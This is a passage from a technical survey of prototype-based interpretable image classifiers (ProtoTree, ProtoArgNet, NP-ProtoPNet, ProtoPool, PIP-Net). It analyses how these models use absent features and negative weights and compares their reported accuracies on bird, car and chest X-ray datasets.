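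### Thousands of absences on ImageNet

Handwritten digits need few components, so Saralajew and colleagues also trained the model on ImageNet. They used an existing ResNet-50 network as the backbone and left it unchanged. The components were blocks of features instead of images, and all 5,000 took their starting values from photographs, five from each class. Like ProtoPNet, this version kept only the strongest detection of each component.

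The model's five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 82.4 per cent of the test photographs. AlexNet, a 2012 network older than the model's ResNet-50 backbone, reached 82.8 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues had not tuned the settings and expected further work to improve the result. The model processed about 370 photographs per second, as fast as an ordinary ResNet-50.

The trained model relied heavily on absences. On average, a class had a positive reasoning probability above 0.75 for 5.2 components and a negative reasoning probability above 0.75 for about 2,782. This imbalance arose during training. Every component started with a high positive reasoning probability for the class that supplied it, and the initialisation formula kept all negative reasoning probabilities below 0.19. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the model uses negative reasoning for rough categorisation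 and positive reasoning for finer distinctions.

A simplified calculation shows how little the required components can contribute. Suppose the 5.2 components are fully required, the 2,782 are fully forbidden, and the rest are ignored. Each then accounts for 1/2,787 of the score, so detecting all the required components instead of none raises the score by only about 0.002. In this experiment, the model was trained to give the correct class a lead of 0.1, more than fifty times as much. For a wrong class to trail by that much, the photograph would have to contain about 280 more of that class's forbidden components than of the correct class's. The calculation leaves out about 2,200 components with lower probabilities, and because there are so many, the real proportions could differ.

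The model may forbid so many components because there are so many classes. As in the Bayesian example, a missing part is strong evidence only against classes that nearly always show it. The absence of a component that resembles a trolleybus window counts against trolleybuses and a few similar vehicles, but not against the hundreds of other classes that rarely show it. The model therefore needs many such absences to rule out all the alternatives.

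The required components are easier to interpret. For each one, Saralajew and colleagues found the training photograph in which the model detected it most strongly and cropped the matching area. Most of the crops made sense for their class, and several classes often shared a component. One component that counted in favour of a dalmatian also counted in favour of a giant panda. Another started as part of an English setter and became important for dalmatians, hyenas and snow leopards too. ProtoPNet's penalty discourages such sharing. But the model has no projection step, so a crop is only the closest example of a component.

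A full explanation of one class score would also have to account for the thousands of forbidden components, but the paper's ImageNet illustration shows no forbidden components, only the ten with the highest positive reasoning probability for each of three classes.

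## 2020–2025: Trees and argument graphs

On ImageNet, the component model weighed thousands of absences at once. A decision tree can use them a few at a time, because the result of each test determines which test comes next. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a decision tree built from prototypes. Each node holds one prototype and has two branches, the right one for images that contain the prototype and the left one for images that don't. Each leaf at the end of a branch holds a probability for every class.

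### How an image moves through the tree

As in ProtoPNet, the backbone turns the image into 49 latent patches. At node n, the model finds the patch z* nearest to the prototype p_n and computes

P(right) = exp(−‖z* − p_n‖)

P(left) = 1 − P(right)

P(right) is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Because this similarity score cannot exceed 1, subtracting it from 1 gives a value for absence, as in the component model.

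During training, every image goes down both branches of every node, divided in these proportions. The share π_ℓ that reaches leaf ℓ is the product of the branch values along its path. The prediction is the average of the leaves' class distributions, weighted by these shares:

ŷ = Σ_ℓ π_ℓ · softmax(c_ℓ)

Here c_ℓ is a list of learned numbers, one for each class.

Suppose three nodes in a row test for a red chest, a black wing and a black stripe near the eye, and a photograph has similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The leaf for "chest, wing, no stripe" receives 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.9, or 0.648. The leaf for "chest, wing, stripe" receives 0.072, and the remaining 0.28 goes to other parts of the tree. If foliage hides the wing and the wing score drops to 0.05, the first leaf's share falls to 0.04, even though the chest still matches. In ProtoPNet's weighted sum, the class score would lose only the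 wing's contribution.

A single node uses a feature in all four ways: a match counts for the classes on the right and against those on the left, and a missing match does the reverse. The node makes no difference to classes whose leaves lie elsewhere in the tree, which amounts to indefinite reasoning.

### From 511 prototypes to one path

A tree of height h starts with 2^h leaves and 2^h − 1 prototypes, so the CUB tree of height 9 starts with 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. Training minimises only cross-entropy, without ProtoPNet's cluster and separation loss terms. Gradient descent updates the backbone and the prototypes, while a separate rule updates each leaf according to the fraction of the correct class's probability that it supplied. Projection onto training patches happens once, at the end, and changes little because the CUB prototypes already lie an average of 0.002 from the nearest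 patch.

After training, most leaves either give nearly all their probability to one class or spread it almost evenly. An even spread over 200 species gives each 0.005. Nauta and colleagues removed every leaf whose highest probability was 0.01 or less. If this removed every leaf in a subtree, they also removed the subtree's prototypes and the node above it, which had only one branch left.

They then replaced the divided routing with a single path, chosen in one of two ways. The first method picks the leaf with the largest share. The second starts at the top of the tree and goes right wherever the similarity score exceeds 0.5, which means a distance below about 0.69. On CUB, averaged over five runs, the first method gave the same answer as the full tree for 99.9 per cent of test images and the second for 98.7 per cent.

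| | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Initial height | 9 | 11 |
| Prototypes before pruning | 511 | 2,047 |
| Prototypes after pruning | 202 | 195 |
| Accuracy before pruning | 82.21% | 86.58% |
| Accuracy after pruning and projection | 82.20% | 86.58% |
| Accuracy with the 0.5 rule | 82.07% | 86.43% |
| Average path length (range) | 8.3 (3–9) | 8.6 (4–11) |

A binary tree has one more leaf than it has internal nodes, so the pruned CUB tree has about 203 leaves for 200 species. Most species therefore have just one leaf, reached by one sequence of results. This is a problem for species with varied plumage. Male scarlet tanagers in breeding plumage are red and females are yellowish, but if the species has one leaf, both must get the same result at every node on the path to it. A tree of height 7 has only 128 leaves, too few for 200 species, and its accuracy on CUB was only 41.8 per cent.

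ProtoPNet's published accuracies are 79.2 per cent on CUB with 2,000 prototypes and 86.1 per cent on Stanford Cars with 1,960. ProtoTree is clearly smaller, but the accuracies are harder to compare because it used a ResNet-50 backbone, while ProtoPNet's figures come from the smaller ResNet-34. For CUB, ProtoTree's backbone was also pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. ProtoTree led by three points on CUB but by only half a point on cars, where its backbone was pretrained on ImageNet instead. Three ProtoTrees combined scored higher than three ProtoPNets on CUB (86.6 per cent against 84.8) but lower on cars (90.3 per cent against 91.4).

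### Reading a path aloud

Nauta and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a scarlet tanager. The path through the tree classifies the bird as a scarlet tanager because it has a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. The same path with the stripe present leads to the vermilion flycatcher, according to *ProtoTree* (2021), a University of Twente news article about the model.

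Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, suggest reading a path upwards from the leaf to find the step that would have changed the outcome. For the tanager, that step is the stripe test. A different result at the red chest test would have led to another part of the tree, with different tests, so this path alone doesn't show which species the tree would have predicted.

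The step "no black stripe" means only that no latent patch came close enough to the prototype. The bird may have no stripe, its head may be turned so that the stripe is out of view, or the stripe may be visible but so poorly lit that the backbone maps it to a vector too far from the prototype. In either of the last two cases, a flycatcher goes left and the tree classifies it as a scarlet tanager, with the same three steps as the explanation.

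The Bayesian example shows how weak such a step can be. Its figures for the stripe are 60 per cent for flycatchers and 5 per cent for tanagers. If the two classes are equally likely at the last node, a missing stripe justifies a probability of only 70 per cent for the tanager. Yet most leaves that remain after pruning assign nearly all the probability to one class. An intermediate similarity score can still express the uncertainty when the model divides an image between both branches, but this information is lost when the model follows a single path.

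A reader can also misidentify what a prototype represents. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) measured how consistently the ten best-matching test patches for each prototype contained the same labelled bird part. The average was 14 per cent for ProtoTree and 46 per cent for ProtoPNet. This measure penalises prototypes that represent a colour instead of a part, but the scores still make it risky to conclude that a stripe is absent because a supposed stripe prototype did not match. In one ProtoTree path, for a tree swallow, a prototype may have matched either the bird's white chest or a curved branch.

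The tree sometimes relies on the absence of something in the background rather than a part of the bird. One node separates the gray catbird from the black tern by checking for a green leaf, because the training photographs usually show terns against sky or water. If the leaf is absent, the tree classifies the bird as a black tern. Nauta and colleagues consider it an advantage of the tree that a reader can discover such a bias.

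A path with seven absent steps and one present step means the model found one prototype and did not find seven others. Any bird, or any other object, with the same results would follow that path, which ends at a particular species only because the tree has ruled out its other classes. In the extreme case, the model finds no prototypes and the image goes to the leftmost leaf. Suppose the path to that leaf has eight nodes, and an unfamiliar object scores 0.1 at every node in the tree. The leftmost leaf receives 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent of the image. Every other leaf requires at least one step to the right, so none can receive more than 10 per cent. Like the blank image in the component model, the object gets a class by default. Nauta and Seifert acknowledge this problem and mention a quick fix, in which the leftmost leaf is kept out of training and the model abstains when an image lands there.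 They expect that better solutions are possible.

In the original paper, Nauta and colleagues present absent steps, which they call "negative associations", as an advantage over ProtoPNet's sum. They argue that these steps reduce the number of prototypes and better mimic human reasoning. The tree does need far fewer prototypes, but this may also be because its classes share them, and the researchers don't separate the two effects. They don't test the claim about human reasoning either, but support it by comparison with the game *Guess Who?*, in which a player identifies one of 24 faces by asking yes-or-no questions. In the game, a "no" is as reliable as a "yes" because every face is in full view and the answer is certainly one of the 24. In a photograph, part of a bird may be hidden, and the bird may not belong to any of the classes in the tree.

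Nauta and colleagues report that prototypes near the top of the tree are sometimes hard to interpret. This matters because every path starts there. They think the difficulty arises because a single patch has to split many species into two groups, and they propose nodes with several prototypes.

### Support and attack

In *ProtoArgNet*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) returned to adding up evidence, but let a match count against a class as well as for it. All classes share the model's 1,024 prototypes. For each prototype, the model computes the cosine similarity to all 49 latent patches, keeps the highest value in its place on the 7 by 7 grid, and sets the other 48 to zero. If several prototypes have their highest value in the same cell, the model keeps only the strongest, so at most 49 prototypes can be active in one photograph.

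A small neural network then combines these grids into 400 intermediate grids, and combines those into one grid per class, called a super-prototype. The class score is the sum of the super-prototype's 49 cells. Ayoobi and colleagues lay this grid over the photograph, with positive cells in green and negative cells in red.

The argument graph is the same network in another notation. Each grid becomes an argument, a positive weight becomes a support, a negative weight becomes an attack, and a constant becomes an argument's initial strength. The translation is exact, so the graph is as large as the network. To make it readable, Ayoobi and colleagues merge intermediate grids that behave alike on images similar to the one they want to explain. Merging 400 grids into 80 left accuracy unchanged, and merging them into 24 lowered accuracy on CUB from 85.4 to 85.1 per cent.

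Their main example is a photograph of a Baird's sparrow whose tail they coloured black. The prototypes for the beak, eye, neck and upper wing lead to arguments that support "Baird's sparrow", and the prototype for the tail leads to one that attacks it. The head is shown in green and the tail in red, but the model still classifies the bird as a Baird's sparrow.

This attack penalizes the presence of a feature. A prototype matches the black tail, and a negative weight makes the match lower the class's score. The accompanying phrase, "this differs from that", could instead suggest that the tail of a Baird's sparrow is missing. Ayoobi and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe red areas as "attacked or unsupported". If the model only failed to find the expected tail, the class would lose some green but would not normally gain any red.

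Such a graph can treat the absence of a prototype as evidence for a class, but this is harder to see. An intermediate argument with a high initial strength can support a class while a prototype attacks that argument. If the prototype doesn't match, the attack has no effect and the argument still supports the class. That support comes from the initial strength, which is a constant, as in the Bayesian example, rather than from any part of the bird.

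Looking at the rival classes can make an attack easier to understand. In one brain scan that the model classifies as meningioma, a usually benign tumour, some regions are red for meningioma but green for glioma, a malignant one. Ayoobi and colleagues suggest that this would prompt a radiologist to re-examine those regions, though they report no test with radiologists.

ProtoArgNet scored 85.4 per cent on CUB and 89.3 per cent on Stanford Cars, higher than any of the eight prototype models in the comparison. Without super-prototypes, its CUB score fell to 81.9 per cent. Ayoobi and colleagues did not test a version without attacks, so the results don't show how much the attacks contribute. They also report shorter explanations, with about 25 active prototypes per CUB photograph, compared with 104 for ProtoTree. But the ProtoTree figure includes matches throughout the tree, and someone following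 a single path reads only about eight.

### Triangles and circles

Most prototype models discard the position of a match. Ayoobi and colleagues used 10,000 artificial images, adapted from the SHAPES data set, to test whether ProtoArgNet can use position. Each image is a 3 by 3 grid of triangles, circles and squares. It belongs to class 1 if some row has a triangle at one end and a circle at the other, and to class 0 otherwise. Knowing which shapes are present hardly helps, since about 97 per cent of random grids contain at least one triangle.

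ProtoArgNet classified 99.8 per cent of the images correctly. The other eight models, including ProtoTree and ProtoPNet, scored between 49.7 and 50.6 per cent, no better than guessing. *Argumentative Interpretable Image Classification* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2024) describes an earlier version of the model, which reached 98.4 per cent on a simpler rule, with the triangle always on the left.

The result shows that ProtoArgNet can learn a class defined by the arrangement of its parts. Ayoobi and colleagues credit the super-prototypes, but their equations for these layers only combine values within each cell and then add up the cells. If each cell's contribution depends only on the shape in it, such a sum cannot express the rule. This can be shown with four images in which every shape is a square except for one triangle at the left end of a row and one circle at the right end of a row. The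 triangle and circle share the first row in one image and the second row in another. In the third image, the triangle is in the first row and the circle in the second, and in the fourth, they swap rows. Together, the first two images contain the same shapes in the same cells as the last two, so the two pairs have equal total scores, and no threshold can put the first pair in class 1 and the second in class 0.

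Some of the information about the arrangement must therefore enter earlier, most likely in the backbone, where pixels far outside a region can influence its latent patch. A cell that appears to show a triangle may also carry information about the circle across the row, which a green overlay on the triangle would not reveal. The comparison covers only prototype models, so it does not show how well an ordinary ResNet-50 would do on the same images.

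## 2021: Fixed negative weights and what a weight's sign can show

In ProtoArgNet, training determines which matches count against a class. NP-ProtoPNet, an earlier variant of ProtoPNet, fixes this before training. Gurmail Singh and Kin-Choong Yow of the University of Regina presented it in *These Do Not Look Like Those* (IEEE Access, 2021). Every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −1 for every other class. These weights never change, so NP-ProtoPNet lacks the last stage of ProtoPNet's training, which shrinks the negative weights towards zero.

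A head with weights of 1 and −1 gives exactly the same probabilities as a head with weights of 2 and 0, which has no negative weights. So NP-ProtoPNet's higher accuracy than ProtoPNet on chest X-rays doesn't show that negative reasoning helps.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Singh and Yow compare their model to someone taking a multiple-choice test, who can improve their chances by ruling out options that are certainly wrong. When an X-ray matches a Covid prototype, the model adds points to the score for "Covid" and subtracts the same number from each of the scores for "normal" and "pneumonia", penalizing those two classes for the presence of the Covid prototype.

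*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Covid-19 Detection With Chest X-Ray Images* (Singh and Yow, 2021) describes the data and repeats the comparison for a later model, Gen-ProtoPNet. The test set has 872 X-rays: 248 of Covid patients, 234 of healthy people and 390 of pneumonia patients. With a VGG-16 backbone, NP-ProtoPNet classified 84.63 per cent correctly, compared with 82.45 per cent for plain VGG-16. For ProtoPNet, the original paper gives 79.73 per cent and the later one 79.93. The earlier figure is probably a misprint, because no whole number out of 872 gives 79.73 per cent, whereas 697 gives 79.93. If so, NP-ProtoPNet classified 41 more X-rays correctly than ProtoPNet.

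The Covid part of the test is easier than it looks. Singh and Yow had 748 Covid X-rays, added a copy of each to balance the classes, and then divided the 1,496 images into training and test sets. If they divided them at random, about five in six of the Covid test images had a copy in the training set. This would inflate every model's accuracy, so it doesn't by itself explain NP-ProtoPNet's lead. Most of the errors may be on other X-rays anyway. Of the 123 X-rays that Gen-ProtoPNet misclassified with the same backbone, 115 showed healthy people.

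### Adding a constant to a prototype's weights

Suppose the weight of prototype j increases by the same amount a_j for every class. The new logit of class k is

z'_k = Σ_j (w_kj + a_j) · s_j = z_k + Σ_j a_j · s_j

The last sum doesn't depend on k, so every logit changes by the same amount and the probabilities don't change. With a_j = 1, NP-ProtoPNet's weights of 1 and −1 become 2 and 0. With a_j = 0.5, ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5 become 1.5 and 0.

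The same result follows from NP-ProtoPNet's own formula. Let S_k be the sum of the similarity scores of class k's prototypes, and let T be the sum over all prototypes. Then

z_k = S_k − (T − S_k) = 2 · S_k − T

T is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The table applies this to the first example in the NP-ProtoPNet paper, an X-ray of a Covid patient.

| Class | Summed similarity (S) | Logit, weights 1 and −1 | Logit, weights 2 and 0 | Probability, either way |
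|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 0.265041 | 0.217986 | 0.530082 | 44.8% |
| Normal | 0.019705 | −0.272686 | 0.039410 | 27.4% |
| Pneumonia | 0.027350 | −0.257396 | 0.054700 | 27.8% |

Covid's lead over normal is 0.245336 in summed similarity and 0.490672 in logits, exactly twice as large. Its lead over pneumonia also doubles, from 0.237691 to 0.475382.

For a given set of similarity scores, the class with the largest sum therefore wins whether the weight for other classes is −1, −0.5 or 0, and the weight changes only the size of its lead. In this example, the probability of Covid is 45 per cent with −1, 42 per cent with −0.5 and 39 per cent with 0.

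Negative weights have no separate effect on training either. Chen and colleagues expected them to shape the latent space by penalising matches with other classes' prototypes. But such a match lowers the correct class's probability even when no weight is negative, because it raises the other class's logit. A network with fixed weights of 1 and −1 has the same loss as one with fixed weights of 2 and 0, for every backbone and set of prototypes. If both were trained from the same starting point on the same images in the same order, they would learn the same prototypes.

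The multiple-choice analogy fails for a related reason. Ruling out an option helps because the remaining options must then share all the probability, but softmax already ensures this, with or without the weight of −1, by making the probabilities sum to one. The weight also can't help choose between the remaining options, because a match with a Covid prototype subtracts the same amount from the scores for "normal" and "pneumonia".

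In *Object or Background*, Singh and Yow (2021) choose the negative weight for a later model, Ps-ProtoPNet, from six values between −1 and −0.1. If the weight is −q, the logit is (1 + q) · S_k − q · T, so the choice only scales the differences between classes by a factor of 1.1 to 2.

The same cancellation simplifies a theorem about this model. Chen and colleagues' theorem on projection assumes weights of 1 and 0, and Singh and Yow replaced it because they found that training hardly ever produced weights of zero. Let D be the most that projection can change one class's summed similarity under the theorem's conditions. The lead of one class over another is (1 + q) times the difference between their sums, so projection can shrink it by at most 2 · (1 + q) · D, however many classes there are. The original proof therefore also covers negative weights, as long as they are all equal. In Singh and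 Yow's version, the correct class's logit can fall by as much as D · (1 + q · (n − 1)), where n is the number of classes. With 200 classes and q = 1, that is 200D, while the lead can shrink by at most 4D. The larger figure overstates the risk of projection because most of the drop comes from T, which lowers every class's logit equally.

### Removing negative weights without changing predictions

At the start of the last training stage on CUB, ProtoPNet's L1 penalty applies to 398,000 weights of −0.5, whose absolute values sum to 199,000. Adding 0.5 to every weight in the head reduces this sum to zero and leaves every prediction unchanged. Weights near zero therefore don't prove that the model has stopped using other classes' prototypes as evidence against a class.

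In the woodpecker example, the displayed prototypes ended training with weights of about 1.05 to 1.18 for their own species, not 1.5. If their weights for other species ended near zero, the difference between the two kinds of weight shrank by about a quarter, so the same similarity scores gave smaller leads and less extreme probabilities.

Any linear head followed by softmax has an equivalent with no negative weights. It is enough to subtract each prototype's lowest weight from all its weights:

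w'_kj = w_kj − min_i w_ij

A rule that forbids negative weights, like the one Nauta and colleagues later adopted in PIP-Net, therefore doesn't limit what an ordinary softmax head can predict, but it can make the head harder to read. Suppose a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow has a weight of 1 for its own species, −0.3 for the Brewer's sparrow and 0 for the other 198 species in CUB. Subtracting −0.3 from every weight gives an equivalent set, with 1.3 for the clay-coloured sparrow, 0 for the Brewer's sparrow and 0.3 for each of the others. The number of non-zero weights rises from two to 199. A match with the sparrow's prototype now raises the score of an albatross, only because the rule doesn't allow the match to lower the Brewer's sparrow's score.

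Among all the equivalent sets of weights for one prototype, the L1 penalty is smallest when the median of its weights for other classes is zero. If more than half of those weights were negative, adding a small amount to all of them would move more weights towards zero than away from it. So if ProtoPNet's last stage has reached its minimum, a negative weight has a relative meaning. A weight of −0.3 for the Brewer's sparrow means that a match helps this species less than it helps the median species, not counting the prototype's own.

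Training may stop before it gets that far. Singh and Yow print the full set of weights for a Gen-ProtoPNet trained with ProtoPNet's penalty, and the first Covid prototype has these:

| | Covid | Normal | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed weights | 3.4212 | −2.8614 | −2.8423 |
| After adding 2.8423 | 6.2635 | −0.0191 | 0 |

Both rows give the same predictions, but this prototype contributes 5.7037 to the penalty in the upper row and 0.0191 in the lower. With only two other classes, a prototype's weights for those classes are never both below zero when the penalty is at its minimum, yet both are below −0.5 for 15 of the 30 prototypes. The absolute values for all 30 prototypes add up to about 79, compared with 30 at the starting weights. Choosing the best constant for each prototype would reduce the total to about 7.

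Singh and Yow list the difficulty of reaching zero weights in training as a limitation. Adding constants to the weights after training would have removed most of the total. The remaining 7 or so comes from prototypes whose weights for the two other classes differ, and no added constant can remove it. For instance, one pneumonia prototype has weights of −2.0958 for Covid and −0.7638 for normal, so a match counts more heavily against Covid than against normal.

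The weights probably grew because the similarity scores in this model are small. In the accompanying example, the highest score is 0.088 and most are below 0.012. The probability of Covid is about 66 per cent with the trained weights, but would be about 41 per cent with the starting weights.

### Reading a weight

A constant added to all of a prototype's weights cancels when one weight is subtracted from another. For two classes A and B, the quantity

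(w_Aj − w_Bj) · s_j

is the number of points by which the match with prototype j favours A over B, and it is the same in every equivalent version of the head. A reader can therefore use it to explain why the model chose one species over another. The sign of a single weight supports no such conclusion unless the reader also knows the prototype's weights for the other classes.

A single negative logit can mislead in the same way. In the Gen-ProtoPNet example, the logits are 0.751 for Covid, −0.624 for normal and −0.621 for pneumonia. Matches with Covid prototypes contribute −0.627 to the normal logit and lower the pneumonia logit by almost as much. The normal prototypes contribute only about 0.003, yet on its own the normal logit looks like strong evidence that the patient isn't healthy.

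In NP-ProtoPNet, a missing pattern gives a similarity score near zero, never below it, and the minus sign comes from the weight. Narayanan and Bergen instead describe the scores as becoming negative when a pattern is missing, and the model as rejecting classes because their patterns are absent from the image.

Even so, as in the Bayesian example, predictions alone can't rule out the reading that the model treats absence as evidence. Suppose a class gained M − s_j points for each prototype of another class instead of losing s_j, where M is a fixed maximum. Every class has the same number of these prototypes, so the M terms would add the same total to every logit and leave the probabilities unchanged. The model's probabilities are therefore equally consistent with a penalty for presence, evidence from absence, and positive reasoning with doubled weights.

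Narayanan and Bergen also warn that negative reasoning could outweigh positive reasoning in such a model if it is very confident about what the image doesn't resemble and only mildly confident about what it does. How much of a score is negative depends on which of the equivalent weights are used. For "normal" in the X-ray example above, the deductions are 0.292 and the positive points only 0.020. With weights of 2 and 0, there are no deductions, yet the diagnosis has the same probability. The concern is still reasonable, because a class can win with low similarity scores if its rivals' scores are even lower, as Covid does in that X-ray with a summed similarity of only 0.265.

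Signs matter more in models that don't compare the classes through softmax. Some medical classifiers give a separate yes-or-no answer for each disease, because a patient can have several. They apply the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each logit z separately. With the logits from the X-ray example, "normal" would get 43 per cent with weights of 1 and −1, and 51 per cent with weights of 2 and 0, which would change the answer from no to yes. The choice of weights can also change whether a model abstains, if it does so whenever its highest logit is below a fixed threshold.

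The printed examples also show why the number of matches can mislead. Eight of Gen-ProtoPNet's ten Covid prototypes have the same similarity score, 0.011572. In the Ps-ProtoPNet example, nine of ten have a score of 0.039552. The most likely reason is that projection moved several prototypes onto the same training patch, or onto identical copies of it. If so, the nine lines with the same score in the Ps-ProtoPNet explanation are one observation counted nine times.

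### Other possible reasons for the higher accuracy

Since the sign can't explain NP-ProtoPNet's advantage on X-rays, the cause must be some other difference from ProtoPNet. NP-ProtoPNet lacks the two layers that Chen and colleagues added to the pretrained network, so it compares prototypes directly with that network's features. It also omits the last training stage, which Chen and colleagues report improves accuracy but which may not help on a small set of X-rays.

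The two models also differ in the scale of their logits. While the backbone and prototypes are being trained, a difference in summed similarity is multiplied by 2 in NP-ProtoPNet and by 1.5 in ProtoPNet. This changes the cross-entropy and so its influence relative to the cluster and separation costs. Whether the change helps depends on the data and the other settings. In principle, ProtoPNet could match NP-ProtoPNet's scale with weights of 2 and 0.

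Gen-ProtoPNet provides some evidence against the importance of fixed negative weights. It keeps ProtoPNet's last training stage and one of the added layers, but uses larger prototypes. With a VGG-16 backbone, these prototypes cover 4 by 6 cells of the grid, and the model reached 85.89 per cent on the X-rays, slightly more than NP-ProtoPNet.

In the Ps-ProtoPNet paper, Singh and Yow ran a larger comparison of the models on 25,658 chest CT scans, again divided into Covid, normal and pneumonia. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

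| Backbone | NP-ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet | Difference | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.23 | 90.84 | 7.39 | 99.03 |
| VGG-19 | 98.23 | 96.54 | 1.69 | 98.71 |
| ResNet-34 | 98.45 | 97.05 | 1.40 | 99.24 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.48 | 88.20 | 10.28 | 99.40 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.83 | 98.81 | 0.02 | 99.32 |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.88 | 98.76 | 0.12 | 99.41 |

NP-ProtoPNet leads with every backbone, but its accuracy varies by less than one point across them. Its lead over ProtoPNet varies almost entirely because ProtoPNet does badly with VGG-16 and ResNet-152 but about as well as NP-ProtoPNet with the two DenseNets. This looks more like a training problem that affects ProtoPNet with some backbones than a general benefit of ruling out classes.

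The order reversed when Stefenon, Singh and colleagues (2022) compared the models on photographs of power lines in *Semi-ProtoPNet Deep Neural Network*. The task was to separate defective from normal structures. With a VGG-19 backbone, ProtoPNet scored 83.33 per cent and NP-ProtoPNet 75.00 per cent. The difference is six of the 72 test photographs, too few to show that ProtoPNet is better at this task.

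The same comparison includes Semi-ProtoPNet, whose weights are also fixed at 1 and −1. It scored 97.22 per cent, the highest of all 14 models, while NP-ProtoPNet scored the lowest. Stefenon and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to using both positive and negative reasoning, and they repeat the multiple-choice analogy. But the two models have the same weights, so the weights can't explain the 22-point difference. Semi-ProtoPNet also has two added layers and larger prototypes, and it doesn't project its prototypes onto training patches. Without that projection, a reader can't trace a prototype to an actual photograph, and Stefenon and colleagues call the model non-interpretable.

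Singh later returned to positive reasoning in *Think positive* (2022), which reports 99.48 per cent accuracy for a positive-reasoning model on chest CT scans of the same three classes. That is higher than any of NP-ProtoPNet's results on CT scans.

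## 2022–2023: Classifiers restricted to positive evidence

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) also favoured positive reasoning, as Singh did. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, they count decisions based on missing prototypes among the faults of earlier models. Their model, ProtoPool, appeared at the ECCV conference in 2022.

Rymarczyk and colleagues mainly criticise ProtoTree. A tree can classify a bird as a sparrow because the image has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, but that description fits many other species. They also contrast recognising a goat by its lack of wings with recognising it by its goatee. They object to using a missing feature as evidence for a class. The objection does not extend to lowering a class's score because a feature is present, and they list ProtoPNet as a positive-reasoning model despite its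 negative starting weights.

They also argue from cognitive psychology that ruling out categories works well when the categories and features are few and fixed in number. With many categories, they say, it takes much longer and is more likely to misclassify something entirely new. They didn't measure either effect. The concern about new objects holds without the psychology, because a class that requires no matches, like the one at ProtoTree's leftmost leaf, can become the default for anything unfamiliar.

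### ProtoPool's shared prototypes

ProtoPool has a pool of 202 prototypes for CUB and 195 for Stanford Cars, the same numbers that ProtoTree kept after pruning. Each class has ten slots, and training determines which prototype fills each slot. Several classes can use the same prototype; for instance, nine car models share one that shows a convex tailgate.

Gradient descent can't make an all-or-nothing choice between prototypes in small steps. Each slot therefore starts as an even mixture of the whole pool, with a share of about 0.005 per prototype, and training gradually sharpens it. The share of prototype i in a slot is

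y_i = exp(q_i/τ + η_i) / Σ_m exp(q_m/τ + η_m)

Here q_i is a learned number and η_i is random noise that varies the choice during training. The temperature τ falls from 1 to 0.001 over the first 30 passes through the data. If only two prototypes competed for a slot, with q values of 0.6 and 0.4 and no noise, their shares would be 55 and 45 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 88 and 12 per cent at 0.1. At 0.001 the first prototype would have practically the whole slot. This method is called Gumbel-softmax. Another loss term penalises overlap between the slots of one class, so that a class doesn't choose the same prototype twice.

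Both devices improve accuracy. On Stanford Cars, accuracy fell from 88.9 to 64.5 per cent when Rymarczyk and colleagues used an ordinary softmax instead, and to 30.8 per cent when they also dropped the overlap term. It is less clear how many different prototypes each class uses. If each of the 196 car models filled its ten slots with different prototypes, about ten models would share each prototype. The reported average is 2.73 models per prototype, which would leave each model with fewer than three different prototypes, unless the average counts something else.

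ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest value on the grid, so a prototype of plain sky or grass can score highly by matching everywhere. ProtoPool subtracts the mean:

score = maximum over the grid − mean over the grid

ProtoPool's "focal similarity" is a prototype's maximum similarity across the image grid minus its mean similarity. In one of the paper's examples, the maximum is 6.10 and the mean 0.52, so the score is 5.58. A prototype that matches every cell equally well scores zero. The score can't be negative, because a maximum is never below the mean, but additional matches lower it. Suppose a prototype of yellow feathers has a value of 6 wherever it matches on a 7 by 7 grid and 0 elsewhere. It scores 5.88 if one cell matches and 2.94 if 25 cells do, so a bird with more yellow on it gets a lower score for yellow feathers. Focal similarity has little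 effect on accuracy. ProtoPool scored 85.5 per cent on CUB with it and 85.3 without it.

The classification head starts with a weight of 1 between a class and its own slots and 0 everywhere else, whereas ProtoPNet sets those other weights to −0.5. Rymarczyk and colleagues write that this initialisation enforces positive reasoning. But they fine-tune the head after projection and state no rule that keeps its weights from falling below zero, so the initialisation encourages positive reasoning but does not guarantee it.

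A shared prototype reveals what two classes have in common, but it can't help the model choose between them if its weights for both are equal. The paper's opening illustration shows two yellow birds, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, which share four prototypes for yellow feathers and each have three of their own. With equal weights, the four shared prototypes add the same amount to both species' scores, and only the other six can separate them. Strong matches with yellow feathers therefore don't explain why the model preferred one warbler to the other.

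With the same backbone and the same number of prototypes, ProtoPool scored 85.5 per cent on CUB and ProtoTree scored 82.2. On Stanford Cars, they scored 88.9 and 86.6 per cent. ProtoTree needed few prototypes, but it was unclear whether this was due to its absent steps or to sharing prototypes between classes. ProtoPool has no absent steps and uses equally few prototypes, so sharing is enough. Its higher scores don't show that absent steps reduce accuracy, because a tree that follows one path differs from a sum over ten slots in many other ways. ProtoPool also doesn't always beat models with more prototypes. With a DenseNet-121 backbone, it scored 73.6 per cent on CUB, while ProtoPNet scored 79.2 per cent with seven times as many.

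### PIP-Net: prototypes learned without labels

Two of ProtoTree's designers, Meike Nauta and Christin Seifert, also stopped using a prototype's absence as evidence. In their next model, PIP-Net, a prototype can only add to a class's score. Nauta and colleagues compare the classification head to a scoring sheet, on which a class scores higher the more of its prototypes the image contains.

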